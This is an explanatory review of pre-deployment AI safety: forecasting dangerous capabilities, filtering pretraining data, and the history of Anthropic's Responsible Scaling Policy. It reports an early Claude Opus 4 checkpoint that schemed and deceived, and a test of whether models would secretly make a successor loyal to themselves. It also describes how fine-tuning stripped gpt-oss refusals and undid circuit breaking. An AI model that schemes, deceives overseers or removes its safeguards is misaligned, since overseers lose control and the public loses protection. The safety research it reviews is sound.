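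The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if it fitted a straight line after a simple transformation, so they classed S-shaped improvement as irregular. Ruan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves and had many more models to help locate the bend. The 39% measures practice at the time, using data from a single earlier study, and not the share of abilities that could ever be forecast. It does mean that a company has to show, rather than assume, that a given ability follows a trend in its own set-up.

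### Predicting the returns to reinforcement learning

If much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a forecast has to cover that too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying how scores rise during this phase. They used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

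R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after reinforcement learning that uses an amount C of computing, R_0 is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that produces half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

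The result is useful but much less impressive than the GPT-4 loss forecast. The curve extended only twice as far as the data it was fitted to, whereas OpenAI's forecast extended 10,000 times as far. The curve also used early results from the same run, so nobody could have made the forecast before training began. When the score is near its ceiling, there may be little left to predict. For example, with invented values of R_0 = 0.30, A = 0.60, C_mid = 10,000 and B = 1, going from 50,000 to 100,000 hours raises the score only from 55% to about 57%. The test problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, while dangerous abilities may well be ones the developer never meant to train.

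Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested that harder case. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once with some coding added. They fitted curves to the results and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were unreliable. Two kinds of curve, one with a ceiling and one without, fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so the team could not have told from those steps whether a run would level off. After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off.

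Cheng and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to models from two families, Qwen and Gemma. On many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one family improved while the other got worse. So knowing how much reinforcement learning a company plans, and on which problems, may not be enough to predict whether an unrelated ability will improve or decline.

### Forecasts when small models score zero

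The most promising recent method deals with abilities that small models lack. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives each model part of a worked solution and measures how its accuracy rises as it sees more of the solution. In one series, the models solved no more than about 2% of school mathematics problems unaided until training reached 10^22 operations. When they saw the solution with half the words hidden, models trained with about a thousandth as many operations scored above 7%.

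The team extrapolates from those higher scores by fitting one S-shaped curve to both model size and the amount of help, on the basis that a hint acts much like extra computing power. If half a solution has the same effect as a hundredfold increase, for example, a small model with half the solution gives some idea of what a model a hundred times larger could do alone. To make the forecast, the team puts the large model's computing power into the fitted curve and sets the hint to zero.

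The main test used a curve fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the performance of one trained with 10^23, a thousand times more. A stronger model that had seen the solution supplied the hints by influencing the choice of each token. The large model solved 25.9% of the problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, using hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

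Some ordinary forecasts failed badly. For one model family, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% on a competition mathematics test for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. But the new method also needs careful measurement. Its average error in the series of school mathematics tests rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the team used only the original single training run at each size.

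van Adrichem and colleagues expect that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when models will acquire dangerous abilities, but they tested only mathematics and exam questions, and left safety tests and long agent tasks to future work. There are some practical obstacles. The method needs correct worked solutions, so a company applying it to weapons would have to write and guard detailed answers to dangerous problems. For agents, the team suggests replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. This could be expensive, since a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model.

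Other recent work forecasts agents' abilities from partly trained models. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on small models for phones and similar devices, reports that direct tests of agents are unreliable during pre-training. The team took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, gave each the same post-training and measured how well it then used tools. It learned to predict those measurements from the checkpoints' scores on 20 simple tests, and the predictions followed the measured results on checkpoints it had held back. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that six pre-trained models could already complete some agent tasks when tested with a method designed for such models, though their ranking changed with the tasks and the surrounding software. Both approaches could warn a developer before post-training starts, but they require a model that is already at least partly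 trained.

Developers can forecast abilities by date before a model exists. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the length of tasks that frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. It found that this length doubled about every six months. On that trend, a model due in nine months should manage tasks about 2.8 times as long as today's best model can. The two-hour level it reported early in 2026 is already out of date. The method also assumes that the next model will be typical, so it can't distinguish an ordinary training run from an unusually large one.

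Misbehaviour may be partly predictable from the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 5,000 questions about which of 16 kinds of failure would appear after fine-tuning on particular data. Frontier models did poorly when simply asked to predict the answers. The team's own method found problematic examples that a frontier-model classifier had missed, but they concluded that forecasts were not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data in practice.

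### Should assessment wait for the model?

These results make a good case that a developer cannot usefully judge a model before it exists. Forecasts have reached a thousandfold or more beyond the data only for loss and a few well-behaved tests. The most damaging abilities usually require many steps, and small models lack them. They also depend heavily on post-training and tools, which the developer may not have chosen yet. The Frontier Model Forum's caution about uninformative tests applies even to partly trained models. A forecast that is too low can also do harm by giving a company a reason to put off security work, and one that is too high might stop a harmless run. On this view, the company's few expert testers should spend their time on the real model.

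To decide which safeguards must be ready, a developer needs only a rough upper bound on the model's abilities, a level it is unlikely to exceed, rather than an exact forecast. Suppose a company has set its danger threshold at 50% on a virology test, the last model scored 20%, and the best guess for the next is 35%, with past forecasts off by as much as 20 points. The upper bound is then 55%, which is above the threshold, so the company should have the stronger safeguards ready. Even if the model scores only 35%, a later model will probably need them. If the model scores 55% and the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to choose between a long delay and going ahead without them.

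Companies already take precautions against risks they cannot rule out in finished models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Waiting until the models were built had not removed the uncertainty about their risks.

The closest evidence on whether such bounds hold comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They used results for thousands of models to estimate the score that only 2% of post-trained models would beat, given a certain amount of pre-training. They then checked each estimate against models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that beat the estimated score was within two percentage points of the intended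 2%. Because the estimates reflect what many teams achieved through post-training, they don't require forecasting any one company's methods.

For difficult mathematics, however, the attainable score for a model of a given size kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for a 13-billion-parameter model, it rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. An upper bound based on the early models would have been far too low, because developers found better ways to train models of the same size. They may do so again for a dangerous ability, and a bound based on past models can't reflect methods nobody has used yet.

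The reply is still convincing for safeguards that take a long time to build, such as security against a capable thief, because a developer that waits for test results will start on them too late. The argument for waiting is stronger for output filters, which the developer can build and adjust around the finished model. It also holds for the final decision to release, which should depend on tests of the model itself. Developers should trust an upper bound more when it indicates danger than when it indicates safety, since a new training method can push a model above it. For the same reason, they should recalculate it before each long round of reinforcement learning. Some proposals would make the quality of a developer's predictions a trigger for regulation.

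## Removing dangerous material from training data

Filtering training data is the clearest way for a developer to address a risk before training. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the pre-training data so that the model learns little about it. The developer can do this without forecasting the model's abilities or assessing the risk.

Companies also filter data for reasons other than safety. Quality filters remove duplicates and badly written pages because models learn more from good text. Copyright filters remove works the company may not use, and privacy filters remove personal details. Safety filters remove material that could help someone cause harm or that might teach the model to behave badly. Even a safety filter may be very basic. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pre-training relies on simple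 rules that exclude certain web addresses or explicit profanity. Such rules would probably miss a paper on growing a pathogen if it contained no profanity.

### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of filtering weapons-related knowledge out of training data. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

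The researchers first had to define the unwanted knowledge. Nobody wants to collect and publish truly dangerous material, so they used stand-ins. These were WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself, and 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

The next step was a screen that took little compute. A language model processed about 15,000 of the papers and extracted 6,178 technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. A program then searched every document in the training set for these terms and kept those with fewer than two of them, which were about 92% of the documents.

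The team then ran the remaining 8% through a small classifier. They had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including ordinary biology papers, so that it could distinguish dangerous papers from those that only shared their vocabulary. The classifier estimated the probability that each document was dangerous, and the team discarded every document above a chosen threshold.

Finally, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text and compared them with an otherwise identical "unfiltered" model, whose data had been through a quality filter but not the biology filter. They made up for the discarded text so that every model was trained on 550 billion tokens. Even the version of the filter that used the most computing added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

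With any such filter, catching more dangerous documents means losing more useful ones. In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. More than a third of the documents in that test set were dangerous. Dangerous documents are much rarer in ordinary web text, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the documents flagged there. The list includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", and a page on how vaccines work could easily contain both.

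Suppose a training set has a million documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous. The keyword list flags 8.42% of them, as it did in the experiment, and catches 98% of the dangerous ones. It therefore flags 84,200 documents, of which 9,800 are dangerous and 74,400 are useful. The developer can delete them all or pass them to a classifier. A cautious classifier might recognise 99% of the dangerous documents it reads and clear 60% of the useful ones, while a lenient one might recognise 95% and clear 90%. (The number of dangerous documents and the classifiers' accuracy are invented.)

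| Filter | Dangerous documents missed | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 200 | 74,400 |
| List and cautious classifier | 298 | 29,760 |
| List and lenient classifier | 690 | 7,440 |

The lenient classifier keeps nine-tenths of the useful documents that the list alone would remove, but it lets through more than three times as many dangerous ones. The better choice depends on how many documents a model needs to learn the subject, which is not well understood.

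O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of strict and lenient filtering over two stages of pre-training, and the choice made surprisingly little difference. On average, the filtered models scored between 29.9% and 31.0% on two versions of the biology test, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The model trained with the strictest filtering, which deleted everything the keyword list flagged, had the lowest biology score and also scored slightly lower on general tests.

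*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. According to *DETER* (2026), which reviews the recent work, token-level filtering gives a better trade-off, works better as models get larger, and tolerates mislabelled data if the developer trains with enough computing power.

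### What filtered models still know

The strictly filtered model did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, in which it had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. When it could see them, it scored about 35%, against 43% for the unfiltered model. Some of the filtered model's remaining performance may come from skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, and O'Brien and colleagues discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

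Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on artificial test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. The researchers instead used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which was nearly as good. They also tried having the small model flag documents and the large one check them. Models trained on data filtered in this two-step way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial documents used to choose the classifier. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to judge a filter, because accuracy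 on examples isn't enough.

With the small classifier, the score on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, coding and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that is already good at biology. Anthropic describes the model's size only as "medium" and does not report what share of the data it removed.

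The only evidence from a large, widely used model is less encouraging. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI then compared the larger model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been halved. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

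However, this is weak evidence against filtering in general, though it is a better argument against removing only part of the material. The two models were not otherwise identical, and the difference OpenAI describes is that the biology data was halved. A model trained on half of a very large set of biology data can still learn most of what the full set contains, especially if the same facts appear in many places.

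No one has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and the cost makes such a comparison unlikely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls pre-training data interventions powerful but warns that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A frontier developer can test its filter on small models, but it then has to predict whether the effect will carry over to the large one, and that prediction has the same weaknesses as forecasts of a model's abilities.

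A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. An attacker could supply such documents, or the model could find them with a search tool. OpenAI trained its test version of gpt-oss to browse the web because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves results on biology tests.

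O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is true, but a model may still help someone understand the document or work out why an experiment failed. The weakness can even be useful to a company that runs the model on its own computers. The company could train a model that knows little about dangerous biology, then connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users.

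Filtering may also be less effective against hacking than against biological weapons. The main experiments tested knowledge of biology and other weapons-related science, where specific facts matter a lot. Hacking mostly requires programming skill, which developers want their models to learn.

### Why timing matters most for open-weight models

After release, a developer that hosts its own model can still screen questions and answers, check who its customers are and close accounts. Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer loses these controls once anyone can download the weights. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai is the Chinese developer that had no published framework of its own in mid-2026. Their framework, published in November 2026, makes recommendations to open-weight developers in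 general.

Safeguards inside the model remain after release, but those added in post-training are easy to remove. OpenAI showed this with gpt-oss by running a short extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, which reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's abilities. Most users couldn't do this themselves, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

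Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore argue that developers of open-weight models must do more of the safety work before and during pre-training. An attacker cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired and would have to train the model on it, which requires suitable data as well as computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard that is by training the filtered models on the papers the filter was meant to exclude, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The protection from filtering lasted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The team also trained its models on ordinary Wikipedia articles to simulate a customer adapting a model for harmless work. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, but the filtered models' biology scores did not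 change.

Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. They think getting good data may be a bigger one. The WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. But much of the relevant science is published, and the researchers did not test how a well-funded attacker with better data would do.

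Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, and it stopped the models from using the paper summaries they were given. But no combination protected against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

Concordia AI and Z.ai say that filtering is one of the most durable defences available and does not harm unrelated abilities, citing three studies. Only *Deep Ignorance* fully supports this. In the second study, Anthropic did not test whether its filtered models resist retraining and left that question for future work. The third, *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering alone made its models easier to misuse.

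The framework also recommends that, before development starts, developers estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between the planned model with its safeguards and the same model without them. This gap tends to widen as models grow, so developers should consider it when choosing the model's size. This goes further than any of the company rules on timing described earlier, but it depends on forecasting dangerous abilities, which developers don't yet do well.

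### Filtering for behaviour

Filtering works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of it. They gave each model ordinary safety training, then some harmless training on school mathematics, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

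The model trained on raw web data complied 38.8% of the time. The model trained only on text with a score of 0 did worse, complying 43.8% of the time. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because it had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it.

Rewriting the harmful text worked better than deleting it. Adding moderately harmful pages, rewritten to explain the dangers, reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests to 33.6%. Compliance fell to 25.1% with invented conversations in which an assistant refuses such requests, and to 20.0% with essays on why the requests are wrong. All the measures together reduced it to 8.4%. These included inserting a warning tag into harmful text during pre-training and generating answers with a method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag. Anyone who downloads the model can switch that method off, so the 8.4%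 figure depends partly on the developer controlling how the model is run.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make a stronger case against removing bad text. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, up to 25% of the data. Adding more 4chan text made a model's output more toxic at first, but it also gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. This made the toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generated text. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text were less toxic after this adjustment and lost less general ability.

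This doesn't mean that a developer should keep weapons research in its data. A model may need to know what an insult is to avoid insulting people, but it can refuse to help build a weapon without knowing how to build one. O'Brien and colleagues argue similarly that behaviour such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small share of documents and are hard to reconstruct without them. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to retraining. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Li and colleagues' correction also requires control over the model while it runs, so it offers little protection once an attacker has the weights.

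Developers can also add examples of good behavior to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to behave badly from reading about AI systems that do. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them thousands of questions with two possible answers each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or, secretly, to the model's own.

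The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad option 45% of the time. When the team removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, that figure fell to 31%. It fell to 9% when they instead kept all the data and added stories, articles and other texts about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data. The team had based these texts on the situations in the questions, which might make the result look better than it is. But on a separate set of questions that they had written no texts for, the figure fell from 40% to 6%.

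The difference persisted after post-training. When the models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the model trained with the added texts chose it 9% of the time. The added texts lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

The result is striking, but in the tests the models only had to choose between two answers. A model that chooses correctly might still act differently during a long task with real tools, and the team's models were too weak to test this. The team also left out reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now a large part of frontier training. The added texts did not prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general.

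### How early the measures have to start

A developer that wants a model never to learn a subject has to filter the data before pre-training, but researchers are working on alternatives that act during pre-training. *DETER* tests whether training on the dangerous documents while periodically suppressing what the model learns from them makes it harder to retrain the model on that subject later. Another approach confines the knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can withhold at release, though researchers have shown this only at small scale.

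The evidence is mixed on when to intervene to change a model's behaviour. Maini and colleagues introduced their warning tags during pre-training in one model and only during fine-tuning in another. After both were trained on harmless mathematics, the first complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* also reports benefits from starting early, either at the beginning of pre-training or a fifth of the way through.

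Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples late in pre-training worked almost as well. After post-training, models that had seen the examples throughout pre-training chose the bad option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in the last 1% of pre-training, using about a tenth as much text. A developer could therefore apply this method to a model it has already mostly trained, and improve the texts without restarting pre-training.

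Later training can also weaken the effects of early measures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image-generating models produced some unsafe images even when a filter had removed every image it judged unsafe from their training data. Further training on only safe images made unsafe outputs more frequent in every case. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found for biological knowledge may therefore not extend to other kinds of filtering.

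### What companies disclose

Most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering of training data for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed public statements about filtering harmful content from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, including those in the technical report for Google's Gemma 3 and the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. None of the companies gave precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, how it did so, or how it checked that the filter worked.

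OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card is typical. It says that OpenAI filtered out "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o, but does not give the share of documents removed or the filters' error rates. Wallace and colleagues also report the halving of the biology datasets and the comparison with o4-mini, which is more than most companies have published. GPT-4o came out more than a year earlier, so OpenAI evidently had such filters for some time before it described their effect.

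The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that safety work on the Beam model included filtering the pre-training data "for harmful content". The measures it describes are removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. It leaves targeted detection of individual harms to future filtering. The phrase "harmful content" is so general that a reader who saw nothing else might assume the developer had removed instructions for making weapons.

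Companies have some reason to be careful about disclosing what they remove, since a complete list of the documents would show attackers what to read. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out, though they reported the share removed, the filter's error rates and the results for a matching model trained without filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest publishing a "data safety report card" with each training set, showing how harmful a sample of the text is and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur in it.

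## Anthropic's promise to pause training, 2023 to 2026

Besides filtering its training data, a developer can decide whether a training run should go ahead. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any company, and committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026 but still postponed a training run nine months later.

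### The first version and its test intervals

The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which paired a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards a model with that ability needed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would have to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

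A rule like this works only if the company tests often enough to notice a model approaching the next level. The rules on testing and pausing have changed a good deal since:

| Version | When Anthropic had to test | When it had to stop training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months | If the safeguards for the next level were not ready |
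| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements | If a model in training caught up with one whose required security was not yet in place |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | No interval tied to training; a report on risks every three to six months | Only for extremely capable models, and depending on what competitors do |

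The first version also required a buffer. A model that passed its tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, leaving room for a further 1.5-fold increase before that level.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and admitted some lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from the danger level. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing buffer seems the most serious, because the intervals between tests were safe only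 if that prediction was reliable, and forecasts of dangerous abilities are not that reliable.

In Version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the buffer, asked for informal estimates of how the model would improve, and doubled the calendar interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a sensible reason, but the calendar interval was the part of the rule that covered post-training, which Anthropic tracked in months because it had no better measure. The company therefore loosened this part of the rule just as post-training began to produce more of the gains in ability.

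### How the pause would have worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. During pre-training, the company planned to track effective compute through the model's performance on relevant data, such as coding and science. When a full assessment was due, staff would ideally finish it within about a month. They had to test versions of the model without safety training, because refusals can hide an ability. As in a safety case, Anthropic had to show that the model was well below a threshold or treat it as having crossed it.

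Crossing a threshold did not automatically stop training. Anthropic first had to put the required safeguards in place, or equally good temporary ones, which it expected to manage in nearly every case. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. The promise to pause applied to other models still in training.

If model A had crossed a threshold and Anthropic needed four more months to secure its computers, Anthropic could start training a much larger model B the next day. It had to pause only when B became as capable as A, measured in effective compute, and it could resume once the security was ready, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not.

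This made some sense, because theft is the main danger during training, and an early checkpoint of B would be less dangerous than A. But the requirement applied partway through a training run, so Anthropic could start training without the safeguards it would later need, and it would discover the first dangerous model by testing one that already existed.

Anthropic also changed the security standard. In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. These are employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be right, but Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month that it first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards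 and so had to meet the standard.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that dropped the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally.

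Anthropic turned some safeguards it had promised to adopt unilaterally into recommendations for the whole industry. The main example is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, roughly level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic still commits unilaterally to its ASL-3 protections and did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but said that ruling it out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and kept only a much higher threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The change had little practical effect for Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had already published a separate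 report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. But under the old policy, being unable to rule out the lower threshold for a later model would have triggered stronger requirements.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or which have probably helped to double the pace of progress. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

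These promises could in principle apply before a training run, because they cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Anthropic would need to know a lot about competitors' plans and safeguards to tell whether the promises apply, and it expects that it often won't have enough information.

The new Risk Reports are a more substantial addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish one that assesses the overall catastrophic risks from its models and explains why the benefits justify them. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges could pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these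 kinds, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding, which may come some time after staff began using the model.

The reports do not have to cover models that are only planned or still in training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and decide on any development plans that follow from it. They can therefore hold a training run, but the policy no longer sets general conditions for starting one.

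Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 (April 2026) made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and required the trust's approval of the reviewers. The trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's board. Version 3.3 (May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for analyses between reports.

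Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. Risk Reports may now describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic must disclose where it has removed material from the public version. Anthropic previously had to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance, but now must share it with at least 200 employees.

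The same version clarified the threshold for automated research. If AI progress is steady or slowing, Anthropic will not count the doubling as having happened, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The promises to delay development apply only to models that cross this threshold.

### Can one company afford to pause?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is competition. Total risk depends on every frontier developer. If one company stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

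It also argued that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky adds that the highest levels of security are not currently possible. If so, promising to reach them before training further would mean promising to stop indefinitely.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The complaint is fair, but the promise was never very secure, because Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. Its board can still do so after consulting the trust.

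The argument from competition is also weaker than it looks, because the old policy already had exceptions for what competitors might do. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept its promise and used this exception if a careless rival got ahead.

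Williams and Freund considered that option and rejected it. They think it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the total risk, even when they added a lot. But the new policy leaves the same temptation, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too. The oversight is better, since Anthropic must then explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, and the board and the trust must approve the report if the argument plays a major role.

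Their view of the rewrite changed as they studied it. At first they were rather negative, mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading developer would also have been a credible sign that the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to act. They doubted that reporting an unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would have the same effect.

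They became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. They would also rather have a company admit what it won't do than retain a commitment it won't follow. They valued the Risk Reports, particularly the coverage of internal models, but noted that Anthropic still largely judges itself. They remained worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

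This assessment seems right about honesty, but it probably understates how the change affects decisions before and during training. Risk Reports mostly concern models already in use. The old rule had exceptions, but it specified conditions under which a training run had to stop, so employees and outsiders could ask whether those conditions had arisen. The new policy gives them much less to ask about until a model is finished.

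### When Anthropic tests its models

Published reports on individual models show that Anthropic has tested them during training and, more recently, before internal use. The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes tests on several checkpoints as well as the final model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early checkpoint schemed and deceived unusually often, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. The warning came before the model was finished, so Anthropic was able to reduce the problem in later training.

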